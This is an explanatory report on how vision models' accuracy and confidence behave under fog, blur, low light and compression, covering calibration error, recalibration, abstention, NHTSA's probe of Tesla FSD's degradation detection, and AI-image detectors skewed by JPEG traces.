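A model is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

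ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. But when answers from different levels of degradation share a bin, their errors can cancel. Suppose the parts inspection system gives every answer in the factory a confidence between 80% and 90%, so that they all fall in one bin.

| Level | Share of factory photographs | Accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy minus confidence |
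|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 98% | 89% | +9 points |
| Mild | 30% | 95% | 89% | +6 points |
| Moderate | 25% | 85% | 88% | −3 points |
| Severe | 15% | 60% | 86% | −26 points |
| All | 100% | 88.15% | 88.3% | −0.15 points |

Between clean and severely degraded photographs, the system's accuracy falls by 38 points but its confidence falls by only 3. It is underconfident on the clean photographs and badly overconfident on the severely degraded ones. The overall calibration error is almost perfect, at 0.15 points, so it doesn't show this problem.

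Some real image classifiers behave a little like this. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six classifiers on ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of damage at five levels. The three newer classifiers were underconfident on clean photographs. As the damage increased, their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so the two came closer together and the calibration error shrank. A buyer who looked only at calibration error might think these classifiers became more reliable as the photographs got worse.

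Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. If the inspection system gave every answer a confidence of 88.15%, its overall calibration error would be zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure of this separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is called AUROC, though "ranking score" describes it better. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

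### Accuracy and confidence by visibility in metres

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured where accuracy and confidence fall on a physical scale. They added artificial fog to as many as 1,000 photographs and tested five small vision-language models with 2 to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The strength of the fog depends on the visibility V and on each object's distance z, which software estimated from the photograph:

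share of the object's light that reaches the camera = e^(−3.912 × z ÷ V)

An object at the limit of visibility, where z equals V, keeps 2% of its light, and grey haze replaces the rest. When visibility is 15.6 metres, an object 5 metres away keeps 29%.

Fauzan and Surya added fog to the images and halved the visibility seven times, from 250 metres to 1.95. They drew a red box around one object after adding the fog, so that the box stayed visible, and asked the models which of four options was inside it. In a separate run, they added a fifth option for abstaining: "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B.

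| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose to abstain when offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so at 3.9 metres the model was getting nothing useful from the picture. Its stated confidence was still 90%. It gave the same confidence for a plain grey image with a red box on it.

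To compare the models, Fauzan and Surya looked for the visibility at which each measure had moved halfway from its clean value to its worst possible value, which is chance for accuracy and confidence and 100% for abstention. Accuracy reached the halfway point at 12.1 to 15.9 metres in all five models. In four of them, internal confidence had still not reached it at 1.95 metres, so the halfway visibility for accuracy was at least 6.2 times that for confidence. Fauzan and Surya call this gap the blind spot. When given the option to abstain, the same four models reached the halfway point for abstention in slightly thinner fog than for accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-2B, that was at about 14 metres, compared with 12.4 metres for accuracy.

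The internal confidence of the fifth model, SmolVLM2, did fall along with its accuracy. But the model was underconfident in clear conditions. At a visibility of 62.5 metres, its average confidence was 70%, and it was right 86% of the time.

Accepting only high-confidence answers would not have protected users of the other models. At visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, and in a similar test with simulated water instead of fog, Qwen3-VL-2B was right in only 45% of cases where its internal confidence was at least 90%. Its ranking score in fog was 0.98 at 62.5 metres but 0.53 at 1.95 metres. Internal confidence was therefore a good way to identify errors when they were rare, but nearly useless when most answers were wrong.

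Fauzan and Surya estimated that the five fog levels in ImageNet-C correspond to typical visibilities from 110 down to 55 metres. Accuracy stayed within 5 points of its value on clean images at all five levels, so a test with only those levels would have made the models look robust to fog.

The figures in metres depend on the software's distance estimates, which nobody checked against real measurements. If all the distances were twice as large, the visibilities would double, but the factor of 6.2 would stay the same. The fog was artificial and perfectly even, and the models were small, so the study doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

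### Stated and internal confidence

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence under damage that imitates poor phone photography. Two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, chose from four options the dish shown in each of 100 food photographs. The study used six kinds of damage, including motion blur, glare and low light, each at three levels.

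Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Severe low light, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise, lowered its accuracy from 99% to 22%, while its stated confidence fell by 2.9 points and its internal confidence by 5.7. Calibration error was roughly 0.02 to 0.12 in most conditions, but in severe low light it was 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for internal confidence.

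Internal confidence ranked answers much better than stated confidence did in most conditions. With severe motion blur, Qwen's ranking score was 0.96 for internal confidence and 0.57 for stated confidence. But some of these scores rest on very few errors. On clean photographs, Qwen got about one answer in 100 wrong, so its internal confidence score of 0.92 depends almost entirely on where that one answer ranked. In severe low light, Qwen made many errors, and its internal confidence score was only 0.62, no better than its stated confidence score.

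A follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tested the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Averaged over all conditions, its ranking score was 0.98 for internal confidence and 0.69 for stated confidence. To fit the model on a cheap graphics card, Ferdous ran it in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. The same compression lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but it lowered the internal ranking score from 0.95 to 0.80, a drop that a developer who checked only accuracy after compression would miss.

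The follow-up also shows that confidence can be well calibrated without ranking well. The uncompressed small model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.011 but a ranking score of 0.56. Its internal confidence had a higher calibration error, 0.053, and a ranking score of 0.95.

However, the same uncompressed model scored 60% in severe low light in the follow-up and 22% in the earlier paper, on what should be the same photographs and damage. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain the gap. Both papers found a large drop, but its size is uncertain.

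Fauzan and Surya found a different pattern in Qwen3-VL-4B, one of their larger models. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, its stated confidence had fallen to 61%, but its internal confidence was still 84%. The results don't contradict each other, because Fauzan and Surya measured average confidence and Ferdous mainly measured ranking. They do mean that a developer has to test both stated and internal confidence on the model in question.

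Evidence on proprietary models is older. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested the stated confidence of GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on photographs with five levels of noise, blur or JPEG compression. On 36 easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model at every level. Calibration error rose clearly with noise for Gemini and Claude but only slightly with blur and compression. On 29 harder questions, calibration error rose with all three kinds of damage. In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added to the photograph, it answered that nothing was unusual, again with 95% confidence.

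Internal confidence can also be stuck near its maximum before the input is degraded. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 open questions about clean photographs. Its average internal confidence was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6%, which gives a calibration error of 0.443. Erol concludes that a confidence threshold would be useless for this model. That is probably right in practice, but calibration error can't prove it, because tiny differences in confidence, such as 0.998 versus 0.9999, might still separate some right answers from wrong ones.

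A much smaller model in the same study, SmolVLM2-500M, had the opposite problem when it described photographs. Its confidence was mostly between 37% and 63%, but Erol counted 92.2% of its descriptions as correct. The test was lenient, requiring only one word in common with a human description. A confidence threshold that suited one task would therefore fail on the other. Erol also tested blurred photographs but recorded only accuracy on them, so the study doesn't show whether confidence falls with blur.

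### Confidence when damage changes an answer

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* examines whether confidence falls on the answers that damage turns from right to wrong, which averages can't show. It uses Bench-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested 13 models with 19 kinds of damage at five levels and compared each answer with the same model's answer to the clean version.

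The gap between confidence and correctness was measured for each answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer has a gap of 10 points and a wrong answer has a gap of 90.

| Answer on the clean picture | Answer on the damaged picture | Share of cases | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +1.9 points |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +67.9 points |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | −51.6 points |
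| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.6 points |

The first row means that confidence fell by an average of 1.9 points when the answer stayed right, and the last that it fell by 0.6 points when the answer stayed wrong. The second row takes slightly more working out. If p is the confidence in the right answer before the damage and q is the confidence in the wrong answer after it, the gap changes from 1 − p to q:

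q − (1 − p) = 0.679, so q = 1.679 − p

Since p can't exceed 1, the new wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 67.9%. If the models were as confident after the damage as before, both averages would be about 84%. Many of these errors would therefore pass a moderate confidence threshold.

Accuracy can rise while the match between confidence and correctness gets worse. At the mildest level, 28 of the 247 combinations of model and damage had higher accuracy than on clean pictures, and in 20 of those the average gap between confidence and correctness grew. The largest gain in accuracy was 1.3 percentage points, or 11 questions, so chance may explain many of these gains.

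The researchers chose questions that small models answered differently at different levels of damage, so the shares in the table exaggerate how often damage changes answers in ordinary use. The changes in confidence are more informative, though these might also differ on easier questions.

### Recalibration

The simplest remedy is to adjust the confidence after the model has answered. Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides the model's raw scores z by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

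probability of option k = e^(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ ÷ T)

With raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first option has a probability of 84% at T = 1 and 63% at T = 2. It still ranks first, so recalibration does not reduce accuracy. Developers choose the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on a set of labelled examples, which are usually clean.

Calibrating a model's confidence on clean inputs works for other clean inputs but often fails for degraded ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) showed this with image classifiers and 16 kinds of damage at five levels. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low under mild damage, but the error rose considerably as the damage increased. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did better under heavy damage. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but they need about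 five times the computing of a single network.

A temperature fitted on clean inputs can worsen calibration on degraded ones if the model is underconfident on the clean inputs. The fitting then raises confidence everywhere, including on severely degraded inputs, where it is already too high. Hekler and colleagues found this with EVA, one of the newer classifiers. Temperature scaling increased its calibration error by 1.8 points at damage level 4 and 3.4 points at level 5.

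Ferdous found the same with Qwen2-VL-2B. The best temperature on clean photographs was 0.5, which squares the odds when there are two outcomes, right and wrong. A confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 98.8% (81 to 1). That suits a model that is right 99% of the time, and the calibration error on clean photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002. But the same temperature also raises a confidence of 87% to about 98%. In severe low light, where accuracy was 22%, the calibration error rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

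Sometimes recalibration makes hardly any difference. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of geospatial models, temperature scaling fitted on clean data changed the calibration error under moderate cloud only from 0.400 to 0.403. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) had more success by adapting the temperature instead of using a single value. Among methods that need no degraded examples, its method had the lowest average calibration error at all five levels of degradation, but the error still rose with each level.

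A more direct solution is to fit a separate temperature for each level. In the factory example, this could raise average confidence on clean photographs from 89% to 98% and lower it on severely degraded ones from 86% to 60%. Some indirect evidence suggests this would work. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that various methods cut one classifier's calibration error at the most severe level of ImageNet-C from 13.8% to between 0.6% and 5.8%. Errors that low suggest the researchers fitted the methods on damaged photographs.

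However, using a separate temperature for each level requires labelled examples at every level and software that identifies the level of each new input. It also does little to rank right answers above wrong ones within a level. In Fauzan and Surya's thickest fog, good recalibration would lower the confidence of nearly every answer to about 25%, matching the accuracy, but it would not show which quarter of the answers were right.

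### Thresholds on internal confidence

A threshold on internal confidence can work without recalibration if confidence ranks the answers well enough. In the follow-up study, Ferdous set a threshold that let each model answer 90% of the clean photographs, then kept it for the damaged ones. In severe low light, the compressed 7-billion-parameter model answered only 39% of the photographs, all of them correctly. Without a threshold, it would have answered every photograph and got 80% right. Per 100 photographs, the threshold prevented 20 errors but also withheld 41 right answers.

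A perfect score on only 39 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The compressed 2-billion-parameter model did worse. In severe glare, it answered 65% of the photographs and got 18% of those answers wrong, so about 12 of every 100 photographs led to a wrong answer that passed the threshold.

### Training or prompting models to abstain

The abstain option in Fauzan and Surya's study needs neither internal scores nor training, but its effect depends on the wording. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the photographs. When the option was "I don't know", it abstained on only 53%, and visibility had to fall to about 8 metres, rather than 14, before it abstained on half. For two other models, the wording made little difference. Asking for low confidence ratings when the image was unclear didn't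 help. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B still gave an average confidence of 96%.

The type of question mattered even more. Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a dog, with the same option to abstain. The four confident models abstained on at most 10% of these questions at 7.8 metres. In the thickest fog, they answered "no" to almost everything, with an internal confidence of at least 92%. An abstain option that works for one type of question may fail for another.

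On clean photographs, those four models abstained on only 1% to 4% of the multiple-choice questions. Abstaining lost them more correct answers in light fog. At 31 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 93% of questions correctly when it had to choose an object, but it abstained on 26% when it could. Even if those 26 abstentions per 100 questions included all 7 that it would have got wrong, it gave up at least 19 correct answers. SmolVLM2 abstained on 96% of the clean photographs, although it could identify 85% of the objects in them.

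Models sometimes refuse to answer without being given the option. Borszukovszki and colleagues found that GPT-4V refused more often than the other two models on blurred photographs and also had the lowest calibration error on them. But they excluded refusals from both accuracy and calibration error, so a model could improve its scores by refusing difficult questions. A refusal doesn't always mean the model has detected poor image quality, either. Gemini refused eight times on safety grounds, probably because it mistook heavily distorted pictures for explicit ones.

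Training a model to abstain can make its other answers worse. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training raised abstention on image questions by 3.9 points and lowered accuracy on yes-or-no answers by 5.9 points. If the model had mainly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, accuracy on the rest should have risen. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trains models partly on blurred and unreadable text and tests them on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. A test needs both kinds of question because a model that always abstained would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones.

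Both Ferdous and Fauzan and Surya recommend a separate check of image quality before the model answers, but neither study tested one.

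## What happens when a car must notice that its cameras cannot see?

Tesla's driver-assistance software has included a separate check of image quality since 2021. The cars see the road through cameras alone, and a "degradation detection system" is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the picture and warn the driver in time. After nine crashes in poor visibility, the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the system works. Even exact figures for how well the software drives in each density of fog are of little use on the road if the car can't tell how dense the fog is.

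### Cameras without radar

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). As part of that change, Tesla developed the degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

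Radar passes through fog and dust much better than light does, so a vehicle that shows up on radar but not in the camera's picture is a sign that something is wrong with the picture. Without radar, the software has to judge the picture's quality from the picture alone, and an empty road can look much like a road where haze hides a lorry. The vision-language models that stayed about 90% confident in fog while guessing had the same difficulty, though they are very different software.

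Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the change in messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. He said ordinary radar added more noise than information and made the car less safe. His argument is coherent for clear weather, when the cameras work well, but weaker for fog, when a noisy second sensor may be better than none. Electrek, which is openly critical of the decision, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

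### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed this to a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver.

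On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

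The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report on June 27, 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla apparently expected no difference in the other six. The summary that opened the new stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends NHTSA's concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

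The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. It also opened a separate audit of whether Tesla reports crashes on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

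### Distances in fog, smoke and glare

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2, NHTSA put 24 requests to Tesla. One of them amounts to a demand for results by level. For clear air, fog, smoke and glare, Tesla has to give:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects an object
- the greatest distance at which it can classify the object
- how accurately it measures the object's relative speed

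For conditions that vary in severity, Tesla must also state the visibility range, fog density or similar measure at which each figure applies. If it has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from the ideal. The list omits airborne dust, even though dust was one of the conditions that prompted the investigation. Smoke may be a reasonable substitute.

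NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers airborne matter or light that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside it, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. The definition suits a defect investigation, but it defines reduced visibility by its effect on the software. The same fog could count as reduced visibility for one version of FSD and not for the next, so comparing versions requires a physical measure of visibility, in metres.

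Detection distances translate directly into speeds. If the software detects a stopped car at distance d, starts braking after t seconds and slows at a constant rate a, the highest speed v from which it can stop in time satisfies:

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) = d

Suppose t is 0.5 seconds and a is 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. At 30 metres per second, or 67 mph, the car needs 90 metres to stop. If thick fog cuts the detection distance to 60 metres, the highest safe speed is 24 metres per second, or 54 mph. A carmaker that has a detection distance for each level of degradation could build such speed limits into the software, or switch the system off below a certain visibility. Either rule fails if the software classifies thick fog as light fog.

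A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, in which its manufacturer designs it to work. Tesla's advertising describes hardly any such limits. NHTSA demands to know whether each of several public statements is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. The statements include Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

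### How quickly a warning has to come

NHTSA also asks for the delays between several events: the obscured area comes into view, the system recognises it, the system decides whether to stay on, the driver gets an alert, and the system hands over control. It wants these delays reported for each condition and severity, and a list of conditions the system cannot recognise.

An example with invented times shows why a second or two matters. A car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a bank of dust with a stopped vehicle hidden inside it, and the driver is relying on the alert.

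| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Dust comes into view, and the system recognises the problem | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| System alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver looks up, understands and brakes | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| Car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 180 m |

If recognition takes one second, the car just avoids a stopped vehicle that is 180 metres away when the dust comes into view. If recognition takes three seconds, the car covers 165 metres before the driver brakes. That leaves only 15 metres for braking, so the car hits the vehicle at about 60 mph and the driver gets almost no benefit from the warning.

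The car can shorten this distance by slowing down on its own. If it slowed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared from the moment of the alert, the total would fall from 180 to about 157 metres. NHTSA asks what the car does with its brakes and steering at or before handover. The time between alert and handover also matters, because if the system switches off one second after the alert, nobody controls this driver's car for another second.

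The best argument against blaming the detection system is that an attentive driver would see the dust and brake without any alert. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because a driver can see glare without knowing whether it is impairing the cameras. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in.

The third row of the table also depends on what the driver was doing. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla about a different feature and worried that it would encourage drivers to rely too much on a partial system. Topka also noted that Tesla's own manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay constant attention. If the driver takes four seconds to react instead of two, the car needs another 60 metres.

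### Missed warnings and false alarms

A more sensitive detector would warn earlier, but it would also give more false alarms. Suppose visibility is too poor for the cameras in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 90 of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other 9,900 produces 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Drivers will probably start to ignore the alerts if about two in three are false.

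False alarms can also make a car brake for no reason. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that, on the same day as the July letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard. In the visibility case, NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards. It also asks for counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detection software, the thresholds they used, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in their training and test data.

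Reports of these counts should also give the delays, because a simple tally counts an alert half a second before impact as a correct detection, even though such a late alert gives the driver no time to act.

The form of the alert also matters, because a driver who is looking at a phone is more likely to miss a silent yellow message than a red one with a sound. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for the reasons and any supporting studies. A quieter alert may be sensible for a mild problem, or for one with many false alarms.

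### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must always be ready to intervene, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, a report on a separate FSD investigation. Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation from glare. Even if it does, fog and dust would still be a problem because they scatter much of the light before it reaches the lens.

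Most of Tesla's evidence is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its marked answers on reduced visibility secret permanently, because competitors could use them to improve their own systems. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The July letter names one internal document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title alone that the document shows the benefits of radar, but its contents are unknown.

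A court ruling in another case may make a small part of the record public. The *Washington Post* had sued for Tesla crash data. In April 2026, a federal judge held that crash narratives and software versions were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing data on the operational design domain would cause harm (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

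Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. The answers about distances and delays were still due in August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as ongoing.

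Tesla has since released version 15 of FSD, and Musk said in December that the system had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). All nine crashes happened before version 15, so they are weaker evidence about cars that now run it.

### Why nine crashes give no crash rate

NHTSA chose these crashes because visibility was poor, so they can't show that poor visibility makes a crash with FSD more likely. They also don't show how often the detection system fails, because when it warns a driver in time and the driver brakes, there is no crash to report.

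Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Tesla publishes one rate for all conditions combined. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives it as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision with FSD on, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. A major collision here is one in which an airbag went off. The invented figures below fit that range.

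| Visibility | Miles with FSD | Miles per major collision | Major collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 99 million | 6 million | 16.5 |
| Poor | 1 million | 0.5 million | 2 |
| All | 100 million | 5.4 million | 18.5 |

In this example, a major collision is 12 times as likely per mile in poor visibility, but the overall rate doesn't show this, much as average accuracy didn't show the problem with the parts inspection system. Even if the real factor were 12, that would not show that FSD is worse than a person in fog, because people crash more in fog too. Comparing them requires the collision rate for manual driving at the same visibility.

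NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility. Tesla could try to divide the mileage by visibility using the cars' own records, but a car that fails to recognise fog would log those miles as clear. Matching each car's time and position with weather station readings would avoid this error for widespread fog, but would miss most dust clouds and the glare on a particular lens.

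## Do artificially degraded tests predict results on real inputs?

Tests on inputs degraded with software only partly predict results on real inputs. They give a fair idea of which models will do better, but a poor idea of how accurate the models will be. For some faults, such as fog, they hardly predict the ranking either. For detectors that judge whether a picture is a photograph or AI-generated, a careless test can even make damage seem to improve their results.

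### What software-made damage offers and what it leaves out

Most of the results by level so far, from ImageNet-C to the fog measured in metres, come from clean files that researchers degraded with software. The tester knows the severity exactly and can show a model the same item at every level, so only the degradation changes. Suppose a tester instead collects sharp and blurred photographs from a factory and finds lower accuracy on the blurred ones. Those may also show different parts, so the tester can't tell whether the blur or the parts caused the drop.

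In real use, though, faults tend to be more common with certain scenes, machines and people. The parts inspection system scored 60% on severely degraded photographs. Suppose this was the average of 70% on milled parts and 50% on castings, with equal numbers of each. If the dustiest lens in the factory is over the casting line, castings might make up 90% of the severely degraded photographs in use, and accuracy on those photographs would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 52%. A test that applied the dust equally to both kinds of part would overestimate accuracy by 8 points.

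Most tests apply one fault at a time. A photograph taken at night with a cheap phone is dark, noisy and blurred, and a messaging app may then shrink and compress it each time someone sends or forwards it. Cheng and colleagues found with pairs of faults in document images that adding up the separate losses in performance is no substitute for testing the combination.

### Simulated and real weather

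*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes street scenes. The models were tested on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, and on clear-weather photographs with the 15 kinds of artificial damage from ImageNet-C, all at level 3. Across the models, the correlation between average scores on the two tests was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect.

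They conclude that software-made damage is a reliable proxy for real damage. That seems generous, because a correlation of 0.76 means the software test accounts for only 58% of the variation between models on the real photographs (0.76² = 0.58).

The results for single faults vary much more. The correlation between results on simulated and real snow was 0.87, but for fog it was only 0.35. Between the "brightness" damage and real night scenes it was 0.27, which is unsurprising because ImageNet-C's version lightens pictures rather than darkens them. Simulated frost predicted the results in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may look similar to a model. But some models are better overall, which raises all of these correlations, so a high correlation is only weak evidence that a simulation resembles the real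 condition.

Correlation also doesn't measure how far scores fall. If three models score 70%, 60% and 50% in simulated fog and 40%, 30% and 20% in real fog, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the simulation overestimates each real score by 30 points. Because the study used a single level of simulated damage, it can't show whether level 3 fog corresponds to any particular density of real fog.

### Why compression matters for detectors of AI-generated images

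Image generators usually make the final picture by enlarging a smaller internal one, which leaves faint regularities between neighbouring pixels. The NPR detector looks for these regularities in two-by-two pixel squares. JPEG compression rounds away the finest patterns in a picture, so it can erase this evidence without a visible change. Other detectors use broader features from a large pretrained network, which tend to survive compression better.

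For all of them, a false negative is a generated image that passes as real, and a false positive is a real photograph that the detector flags as generated.

### When the file format gives away the answer

In many test collections the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files, which lose no image data. A detector can then score well by recognising the traces of JPEG compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) checked for this with detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection of this kind. Compressing the generated images made the detectors much more likely to classify them as real, but this could have happened because compression erased the generators' traces. The study therefore repeated the test with real photographs that had been stored without loss, since real photographs have no such traces to erase. The more these were compressed, the better the detectors recognised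 them as real, so the detectors had partly learned to treat compression as a sign that an image is real.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found a related problem in detectors that are not trained on labelled examples. One of these detectors compresses and rebuilds a picture using part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, then measures how much the picture changed. Generated pictures tend to change less than real ones. Zhou and Wang tested this detector on 800 real photographs and 700 images from seven generators, measuring the change with either of two older networks, AlexNet or VGG. The table gives the ranking score, which here is the chance that the detector rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one.

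| Version | Before the added compression | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original files | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet, all files first encoded at quality 95 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG, original files | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG, all files first encoded at quality 95 | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

With the original files, heavy compression seemed to improve the AlexNet version by 0.022. The real photographs were already JPEG files and the generated images were not, so the added compression changed the two classes differently. When Zhou and Wang encoded all the images the same way, the gain halved to 0.011. Both gains are small for a test of 1,500 images.

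The remaining gain came from one old generator, BigGAN, whose score rose from 0.879 to 0.979. Each generator contributed 100 images, so the overall score is the average of seven scores, and BigGAN alone raised it by 0.014. The other six scores must have fallen by about 0.004 on average. The apparent gain also depended on resizing the pictures before scoring them. When Zhou and Wang kept the original resolution, compression lowered the AlexNet score from 0.735 to 0.693, even without the correction.

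Encoding every image as a JPEG at quality 95 doesn't make the real and generated images quite equal. The real photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated ones once, and double compression can leave its own traces. A stricter test would start from real photographs that were never compressed.

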